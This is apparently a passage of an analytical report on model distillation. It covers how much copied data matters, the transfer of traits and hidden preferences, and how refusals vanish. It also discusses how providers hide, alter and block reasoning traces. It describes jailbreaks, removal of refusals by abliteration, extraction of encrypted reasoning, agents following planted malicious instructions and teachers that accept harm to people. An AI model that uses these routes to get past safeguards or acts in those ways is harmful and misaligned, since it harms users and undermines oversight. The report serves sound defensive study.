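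| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.4 million | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Five companies, September report | 190 million | 190 billion | 1.9 trillion | 4.8 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 needs around 4 billion tokens of data, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. In February, Lambert called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That is reasonable given that some of them involved grading or rewriting politically sensitive answers. But the number of exchanges alone doesn't prove the effect was negligible, since 150,000 long reasoning traces would be nearly as much data as the models distilled from R1 needed. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks, about 80 times as many, so Lambert's argument about DeepSeek's small volume no longer holds.

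For Moonshot and MiniMax, Interconnects already accepted that the data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. The volumes therefore support the view that distillation can matter a lot in fine-tuning. They don't support the "critical core" claim, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the data the companies kept, or how well their models would have done without it. The trillions in the last row are probably far too high, since not every exchange produced training data.

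Differences in computing power also suggest a rough limit on how close copies can come. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computation needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence for this is thin. For example, Olmo 3 beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. If the guess is right, distillation substantially narrows the computing gap, but MiniMax and Zhipu still have to make up the rest.

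Lambert himself describes buying answers through an API as a way to obtain more computing power when chips are scarce, so he disagrees with Wildeford and Bearman less than their headlines suggest. Sources disagree more sharply about what would happen if laboratories lost access to those answers, though their forecasts are not based on experiments. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that a teacher's data is a very good way to get a model to start reasoning, but that losing it would not hold Chinese laboratories back massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for laboratories that rely on it, with independent ones hit harder than big technology companies.

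### An experiment that would isolate the contribution

Even with full access to a company's records, distillation's share of a model's ability would be hard to define, because the stages of training affect each other. Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of tasks. Distillation alone raises this to 45%, reinforcement learning alone to 50%, and both together to 70%. Distillation adds 25 points if counted first and 20 if counted last. The interaction could be much stronger on hard tasks, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from in reinforcement learning until a teacher's examples help it solve some of them.

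A better question is how much worse the finished model would be without the teacher. To answer it, a laboratory could train three copies of one base model on the same prompts:

- One learns from the outputs of a closed frontier model.
- One learns from open-weight models whose licences allow it.
- One learns from its own best attempts, filtered by programs that check answers.

All three copies would then get the same reinforcement learning, and the second and third would also get extra computation worth the first one's API bill. Testers would compare the copies on new, private tasks at several points in training and repeat the runs to measure chance variation. The difference between the first and second copies would show how much access to the closed model added beyond what anyone can download.

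No published experiment does all of this. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model but didn't combine the two. OpenAI's study did combine them, but both of its students learned from the same closed teacher, so it measured only the value of the exact reasoning traces. The base model would also have to be chosen carefully. If its pretraining data already contained many of the closed model's answers from the web, all three copies would have learned from that teacher, and the experiment would underestimate the closed model's contribution.

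## Which traits and safeguards a copy inherits

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers is also exposed to the teacher's writing style, preferences, mistakes and refusals. The student can acquire either the teacher's abilities or these traits without the other.

A copy easily picks up the original model's style because every answer contains it. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's answers learned to write lists where ChatGPT did, but their knowledge barely improved. Preferences are harder to trace because an answer can pass one on without mentioning it.

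### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the paper's main experiments:

1. They used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved a particular animal.
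2. This teacher continued sequences of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, and the team kept 10,000 of the remaining completions.
4. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the prompt about the animal.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal.

A control student learned from numbers the model wrote without the prompt. Comparing the two students separates the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of training on numbers.

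The students of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B often adopted the teacher's favourite. The effect was even larger for some politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher whose favourite was Trump. The training data gave almost no visible clue, and a simple classifier scored only 0.53 at telling a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, where 0.5 is guessing.

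The effect varied by animal and by model, though. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers generated by teachers that preferred those animals. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral showed almost none. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, again with neutral teachers as controls. But in the summary-writing task, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

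### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues' paper also includes a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. To illustrate, suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its output on number prompts is $a+2b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ by 0.5, which also raises its number output by 0.5.

A student with the original parameters then learns to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so it raises $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2. The student's preference for owls is now stronger, although none of its training examples mentioned owls.

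More generally, let $u$ be the small change in parameters that produced the teacher, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ju$. One small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference moves the student by $s=\eta J^\top Ju$, and

$$u\cdot s=\eta\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2\ge 0$$

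The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting parameters may do so. If its number output were $2b-a$, matching the same rise would lower $a$ by 0.1, weakening its preference for owls.

This calculation covers one small step with exact outputs, while real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text. It also assumes the teacher acquired its trait through training. Van der Weijden and colleagues gave their teachers a trait with a system prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged, so the calculation doesn't fully explain their results.

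In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile even when teacher and student share a starting point. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Their Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the team removed Qwen's standard system prompt for the test, the rank-32 figure fell to 12.9%. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of an add-on.

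Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8, so their replication doesn't answer this objection. Nief and colleagues couldn't test the OpenAI models from the original study in the same way, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Someone who copies Claude or GPT through an API normally starts from a different base model, so subliminal learning through unrelated data is probably a minor concern for them. It matters more to a company that distils one of its own models into another with the same base.

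### Tendencies carried by ordinary answers

Copiers rarely train on random numbers, and ordinary answers seem to carry traits further. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its objective and avoiding harm to people, one version accepted the harm more often and the other avoided it more often. All the teacher models then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

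They trained students with different base models on these answers and tested them on new scenarios. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful action:

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

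The Granite result matters more for outsiders because it shows that a student can pick up a teacher's tendency from correct answers to harmless questions even when the two are from different model families. IBM makes Granite, and the teacher came from Alibaba.

Part of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two altered teachers would have chosen different words. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of the training loss, the gap between the Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens didn't shrink it. The gap remained when another model rewrote the answers, and it also appeared when the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them.

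A real copying campaign may have a smaller effect than Tang and Yen found, because they chose teachers that differed sharply on one trait. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the Granite students of those teachers barely differed. Tang and Yen also trained their students through add-ons rather than changing all the parameters, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply too. The teachers had no consistent effect on how often students answered directly harmful requests, so a cautious teacher doesn't necessarily produce a student that refuses them.

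### Why an attack on the copy may work on the original

A student can also inherit its teacher's mistakes and other weaknesses. Tang and Yen cite earlier work in which backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) survived distillation.

Shared weaknesses make a copy useful for preparing attacks. Suppose a spam filter adds up 1,000 features of an email, each multiplied by a weight, and an outsider has trained a copy with similar weights. The outsider can calculate which small change to an email lowers the copy's spam score fastest. Relative to the best possible change of the same size, its effect on the original's score is

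$$\cos\phi=\frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\hat w\rVert}$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are the weights of the original and the copy. If this is 0.8, the change is 80% as effective as one calculated from the original itself. A change in a random direction would typically be about 3% as effective. Neural networks aren't linear, but a similar argument applies to small changes if the two networks respond to an input in similar ways.

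Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a substitute model on a remote image classifier's labels and used it to find images that the remote classifier got wrong (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2017). Wallace and colleagues did something similar in 2020 with their copies of commercial translators.

It is less clear how well attacks designed on a copy work against current chatbots, which have safety training and filters that the copy may lack. In a September 2025 test by CAISI using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison answered 8%. This shows that a jailbreak's success on one chatbot can be a poor guide to its success on another, though the test didn't involve attacks designed on a copy.

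### How refusals disappear

A copier can unintentionally leave refusals out of the training data. Suppose a copier sends 10,000 programming prompts and the teacher refuses 200. A filter that keeps only programs that pass their tests discards all 200 refusals. The student is then trained on at most 9,800 examples, all of which show the teacher helping. A copier who asks only about mathematics may never receive a refusal.

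A student that starts from an assistant can already refuse requests, but further training can weaken this ability. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested small assistants before and after training on a harmless instruction dataset. Some students learned only from the dataset's reference answers, while others also learned from the token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. The team also compared a chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's text from the model's, with a plain format that omits them.

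The figures are the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer on two standard benchmarks:

| Student and benchmark | Before | Reference answers, chat format | With teacher, chat format | With teacher, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
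| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

The second column of figures is the most useful for judging distillation. Gemma became far more compliant on SORRY-Bench without any teacher, and adding one made little difference. Qwen showed the same pattern on both benchmarks. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on harmless data, regardless of who wrote the answers. Llama is an exception on HarmBench, where the teacher added about 17 percentage points.

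The plain format preserved more refusals, but the students improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals mainly to the student's format. Their breakdown only partly supports this, since Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate reached 51.4% when both teacher and student used the chat format but 18.3% when only the student did.

Refusals can also transfer if the developer wants them to. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a safety teacher that refused nearly every request, even harmless ones. Its students learned from its safety behaviour but remained willing to answer harmless questions.

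Safety training after distillation can change a student's refusals far more than the choice of teacher does. Tang and Yen gave their students further safety training and used HarmBench to measure how often they complied with harmful requests. For the Qwen student of the unaltered teacher, training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the rate from 21% to 7%, while supervised fine-tuning on prompts from the same safety dataset raised it to 60%. The teacher's influence persisted more in the harm scenarios. Even after the training on pairs, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the unaltered one.

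### Safeguards outside the model

Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards, and OpenAI warns that a student model can learn advanced abilities without inheriting the safeguards. Anthropic's post includes no test of this, and OpenAI's study of cyber skills measured what the student models could do but not what they refused to do.

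A copy doesn't inherit safeguards that operate outside the original model, because the model's answers don't contain them. A provider can use classifiers to screen requests, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban customers. At most, a copier can see that a request was blocked and train the copy to decline similar ones, but the copy still can't check whether the same customer sent a hundred related requests from other accounts.

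The copier can build safeguards to replace those the copy doesn't inherit. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai (Zhipu) says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company planned to restrict sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so someone who runs it on their own computers can leave out the screening.

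### Official tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

Government tests support the companies' warning about weak safeguards, but the results vary widely between models and tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that asked an agent to develop working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

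UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. A lack of refusals doesn't make a model as capable as its supposed teacher, but it lets users use all the ability the model has.

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models partly reflects external filters. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison fairly represents what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it, but not how the models compare without filters.

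None of these evaluations tested whether distillation caused the weaknesses. Differences between the accused companies' models suggest that much depends on the developer. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In 2026, CAISI tried public attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, although Anthropic accuses both models' developers of distilling Claude. GLM-5.2 is about a year newer, so general progress could explain part of the difference.

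CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This tendency probably came from DeepSeek's own training data and decisions, rather than by accident from Claude or GPT. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek deliberately used Claude to write politically acceptable answers.

GLM-5.3 shows why weak safeguards are poor evidence of what a copy inherited. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic cites Z.ai as a company that tried to distil Claude while developing this model. Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 still refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic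 also said that simple techniques could get past the model's safeguards. These results show that Z.ai's protections were inadequate, but not whether the model would have refused more if Z.ai had never used Claude's answers.

Even strong refusals wouldn't fully protect an open-weight model, whether or not its developers distilled another model. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, for instance by "abliteration", which edits the model to suppress them.

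## What providers withhold, alter and block

Nobody can recall a copy once its maker has published the parameters, so a provider's best chance to prevent copying is while someone is still collecting its model's outputs. The provider can withhold the most useful outputs, alter outputs so that they make poor training data, or block the people who collect them. All three measures also affect customers who aren't copying the model.

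### Hidden reasoning that customers carry

Google and OpenAI restricted log-probabilities in 2024, and providers now also withhold reasoning traces because copiers can learn so much from them. The customer gets a summary instead, but the model often needs the full trace to resume its reasoning. For example, an agent looking up hotel prices pauses its reasoning until the prices arrive. If it had already worked out that the trip must end by Friday, and the summary left that out, it could book the wrong dates.

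Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that the customer's software has to store the transcript and send it back with each request in several common set-ups, including those where the provider promises to retain no data. Providers therefore return the reasoning with the answer as an encrypted block, which the customer can store but not read. The server rejects the block if even one bit has changed. Otherwise, it decrypts the block when the next request arrives, and the model continues from there.

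Encryption alone doesn't restrict where someone can use a block. In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning by reusing blocks outside their original context, and the providers then blocked the reported methods. The people behind the July campaign tried something similar. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said they had not broken the encryption either.

OpenAI's first repair was incomplete. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint found another way to recover the model's reasoning in August, through a feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint a $6,000 reward. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but didn't report training a model on the recovered reasoning. Providers need to apply the same checks to every feature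 that accepts an encrypted block.

### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

One remedy is to store the reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a reference number. The customer then has no block to move around, though the server still has to check that the account using the number owns the conversation. The provider also has to keep possibly sensitive text for every open conversation, which conflicts with some customers' requests for no retention.

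The alternative is to bind each block to the user and conversation it came from. Standard cryptography offers a way to do this, called authenticated encryption with associated data. The server encrypts the reasoning $r$ with a secret key $K$ and attaches a description $a$ of the context:

$$c=\mathrm{Enc}_K(r;\,a),\qquad a=\left(\text{organisation},\ \text{model},\ H(\text{earlier messages})\right)$$

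$H$ is a hash, a short fingerprint of the messages that changes if a single character is edited. When the block $c$ comes back, the server recomputes $a$ from the new request, and decryption fails unless it matches the original. This rejects blocks from another customer's account, because the organisation differs, and blocks from another conversation, because the hash differs.

OpenAI and Anthropic have described rules with much the same effect, though they may not use this exact construction. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

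Anthropic introduced its restrictions model by model, according to the French technology site KultureGeek. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation, and older Claude models can't read the newer ones' traces. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

Developers have legitimate reasons for some of what these rules prevent. They cut old messages to save money, correct a faulty tool result, or hand a conversation to a cheaper model halfway through. Under strict binding, each of these changes makes the model lose its earlier reasoning. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software to work with Anthropic's new restrictions.

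Binding also can't prevent a model from writing out its reasoning in the conversation the reasoning belongs to. Providers have to train the model not to do that, or use a filter to catch the request or the leaked reasoning.

### Making a trace teach badly

If customers can see the reasoning, a provider can still try to make it useless for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher model picks each token. Ordinary sampling uses the logits $z_t$, divided by a temperature $\tau$. The new method adds a second term:

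$$P(t)\propto\exp\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(t)\right)$$

$\Delta(t)$ estimates how much training on token $t$ would harm a student model, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the provider gives that estimate. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher samples normally.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a model of its own as a stand-in. Let $\phi$ be the stand-in's parameters and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on the tasks that students should fail, such as mathematics problems. A training step of size $\eta$ on token $t$ moves $\phi$ by $\eta\nabla\log p_\phi(t)$, which changes the loss by about $\eta\Delta(t)$, where

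$$\Delta(t)=\nabla\ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla\log p_\phi(t)\approx\frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon\nabla\ell}(t)-\log p_\phi(t)}{\epsilon}$$

Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, so the method uses the approximation on the right. The provider shifts the stand-in's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the tasks, then runs the damaged and undamaged versions alongside the teacher. The provider boosts tokens to which the damaged version assigns a higher probability than the undamaged version does.

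Here is what this could do to one choice of word, with invented numbers and $\tau=1$:

| Next word | Teacher's logit | $\lambda\Delta$ | Normal probability | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 3.0 | −1 | 54% | 13% |
| then | 2.8 | +1 | 45% | 82% |
| carrot | −1.0 | +2 | 1% | 5% |

Replacing "so" with "then" makes no difference to the reader. But "carrot" is now five times as likely, and words like it will turn up regularly in a trace of several thousand tokens.

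Savani and colleagues tested the method on two collections of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. At settings where the teacher was equally accurate with this method and with ordinary sampling, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Zico Kolter gave figures for a teacher that solved 80% of the problems. Students trained on altered traces scored about 45%, compared with 62% for those trained on ordinary ones. Most of the altered traces read well, but some contained oddities such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

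The comparison holds the teacher's accuracy at 80%, so it doesn't count any accuracy the teacher lost to get there. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) argues that the leading methods of this kind, including Savani and colleagues', significantly harm the teacher as well as the student and are therefore impractical. That paper proposes a rival method, which modifies traces after the teacher has written them, so stressing this weakness helps its case. The two accounts are compatible, because antidistillation sampling may harm students more than other methods do for the same loss of teacher accuracy and still reduce the teacher's accuracy by more than paying customers would accept.

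It is also doubtful whether the damage lasts. Kolter himself said that filters could probably get around the method. Another model could easily spot computer codes in a school problem, though it would have more trouble spotting a preference for "then" over "so". Rewriting the whole trace would replace many of the chosen words, but it might not remove everything. In Tang and Yen's experiments, students picked up a teacher's tendencies even after another model had rewritten the teacher's answers.

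A copier may not need the original reasoning trace, because Zhang and colleagues' inversion method generates a new one from the answer. Altering only the reasoning does not block this method. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after distillation undid much of the benefit of the defences they tested. These results suggest that altered traces mainly deter copiers who train directly on whatever they collect, which well-funded laboratories rarely do.

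### Altering a suspect's answers

The providers that copiers most want to imitate already hide their models' reasoning traces, so they can only alter the summaries, answers and tool calls that customers use. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" only to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them.

The alteration has to be subtle because, according to the same advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect and look for countermeasures. An altered answer that passes those checks will probably also fool an honest customer. For example, a provider might wrongly suspect a hospital's software team because it sends thousands of similar requests a day. If the provider blocks the team, the team can complain or switch to another model, but if the provider instead gives it code with a rare error, the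 team may install the code without ever learning that it was under suspicion.

A provider could alter a response without making it wrong, for example by watermarking it, shortening the explanation or leaving out the summary of the reasoning. An honest customer would lose little, but these changes would also reduce the data's value to a copier less than deliberate errors would. The provider would need far stronger evidence of copying to insert errors than to ask a customer for identification, and errors would be hard to justify at all where the answer could affect someone's health or safety.

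### Classifiers, linked accounts and bans

Providers block individual requests using a classifier, a model that estimates whether a request is an attempt to extract reasoning. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Such designs usually pair a first check that uses little compute with a more careful second one. If the first wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 5% of those, the two together would wrongly flag 0.1% of all legitimate requests.

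KultureGeek reports that internal and external testers attacked Anthropic's classifiers and that the company fixed the weaknesses they found. The classifiers cover Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the Opus and Fable models from version 5 on. Less capable models may not have them.

OpenAI checks both the model's inputs and its outputs, OKDIARIO reports. Its output classifiers also screen the data that the model passes to tools, since reasoning can leak there too. The company trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning but still explain their answers to people with a legitimate reason to ask.

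A classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning will miss a campaign made up of ordinary questions, which is recognizable by its repetition. According to AI News, a prompt that looks harmless by itself is part of a clear pattern when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A provider can look for such groups by tracing links between accounts. Accounts A and B may have paid with the same card, B and C may have signed up from the same internet address, and C and D may use the same unusual prompt template. These links connect A to D even though the two share nothing directly. If the provider bans all four at once, the operator can't move work from a banned account to the others. But students at a university also share internet addresses, and thousands of developers use the same templates from popular open-source tools. A provider that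 accepts weaker links will catch more of a campaign's accounts but also ban more legitimate users.

OpenAI says it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and that the pace rose markedly over the summer. It also tightened its sign-up controls, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Anthropic says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September, it has also charged customers for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive.

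### What the companies' figures measure

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI published test results on 20 November. They give the average success rate of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and on GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The last two columns show how many attempts a copier would need to collect 1,000 traces, the number that the s1 model learned from, if each success produced one trace:

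| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts for 1,000 traces, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 1,850 | 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 4,400 | about 111,000 |

A copier would use whichever route was easier, so the relevant success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a factor of 60 rather than the 270 in the first row. That is still a large improvement, because 111,000 attempts give the company many more chances to notice a campaign and ban its accounts.

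OpenAI ran these tests itself, using automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. The attackers had no access to the model's internals, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The results are averages over six attacking models, so the best attacker may have done considerably better than 0.2% or 0.9%. For example, the average would be 0.2% if five models failed completely and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time. The comparison also changes both the model and the safeguards, so their separate effects can't be determined. OKDIARIO's detailed account gives no figure for how often the new safeguards refused legitimate requests.

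Anthropic's figure describes real traffic rather than a test. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens" than before. KultureGeek points out that Anthropic made the measurements itself and that nobody has independently audited them.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose copiers took 100 million tokens that the company detected and 20 million that it missed. If new defences cut the detected amount to 1 million but didn't change the missed amount, the measured fall would be 99%, while the real fall would be about 83%. Anthropic also says that it hasn't yet faced an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system, and that it doesn't know how long the protection will last.

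Neither company's figures cover copiers who collect only answers, summaries and tool calls. OpenAI's study of cyber skills suggests that this data is still valuable, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning could slow a competent laboratory by much less than 99%.

### What an error rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. The Reuters report doesn't specify whether this refers to requests, conversations or customers. If it refers to requests, a classifier with a 0.1% rate would block 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate ones. If the same traffic also included 10,000 extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

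Agents make wrongful blocks a bigger problem because they send many requests per task. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 3.9% of 40-request tasks would have at least one wrongful block. In practice the mistakes probably aren't spread evenly, and someone who studies how models reason might see them every day while a customer who asks for recipes may never see one. Anthropic charges for blocked requests only where it estimates the filter's error rate is below 0.1%, but some honest customers will still pay for requests that got no answer.

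### Researchers and auditors

Some people need the outputs that providers now hide. An auditor may want to know whether a model recognised that it was being tested, or why it rejected a job applicant, and a summary of the model's reasoning can leave that out. If the auditor asks the model for its full reasoning, the request looks much like an extraction attempt. Restrictions on log-probabilities also make it harder for outsiders to check which model a provider is really running.

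When a provider makes exceptions, it decides who may examine its product. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but didn't clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. A competitor is an unusual evaluator, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to be careful. But a provider would have the same discretion over a critical academic's access, so there is a good case for letting an independent body choose some of the people who get full access.

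Outside testing also improves the defences. Panfilov et al. and Xint found the flaws in encrypted reasoning by trying to extract the reasoning, which is what classifiers and bans are meant to stop. Providers that want more such reports need to tell researchers in advance what they may test and how to avoid a ban.

Open research projects are in a weaker position because some train on closed models' outputs. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* acknowledges that the Olmo models, which the research institute Ai2 releases openly, are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models. It calls using closed APIs this way a long-standing grey area. Strict enforcement could hurt such groups more than the campaigns it targets, since a university team with one account in its own name is much easier to ban than a network of thousands of false identities.

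Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they make new restrictions permanent. That question matters a great deal for hidden traces and broad bans, which are certain to hinder research but whose benefit depends on how much they slow down a copier. It is less important for measures such as binding, which stop one customer from using another's reasoning and would be worth having anyway. Providers could avoid some of the conflict with research by giving research groups permission to use distillation for specific projects. CNAS (2026), a think tank, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer distillation tools to business customers.

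### Campaigns that move to another provider

A defence that works for one company may send copiers to another. According to IBTimes UK, the anonymous sources behind The Information's allegations about GPT-6 Astra also claimed that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI and its looser API defences.

The shift is plausible, but the timing suggests that it increased copying from OpenAI rather than started it. The campaign that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot took place in July, before Anthropic's restrictions began on 31 August. GPT-6 Astra was also OpenAI's flagship model, so copiers had a reason to want its outputs whatever Anthropic did. If the claim is right, Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% overstates how much harder copying became, because some of the collection moved elsewhere. OpenAI's stronger defences in GPT-6.2 could move it again.

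Copiers can also reach the same model through a less careful seller. Cloud platforms and resellers offer Claude and GPT models, and they may not see the same warning signs as the developer. In September, OpenAI said its next step was to give versions hosted by partners the same protections as its own products. The American agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare activity so that they can recognise a campaign spread across all of them. This would make it harder for copiers to escape a ban by changing supplier, but it would also make it harder for customers who were banned by mistake. Companies that share lists of suspects therefore need to share corrections and give customers a way to appeal.
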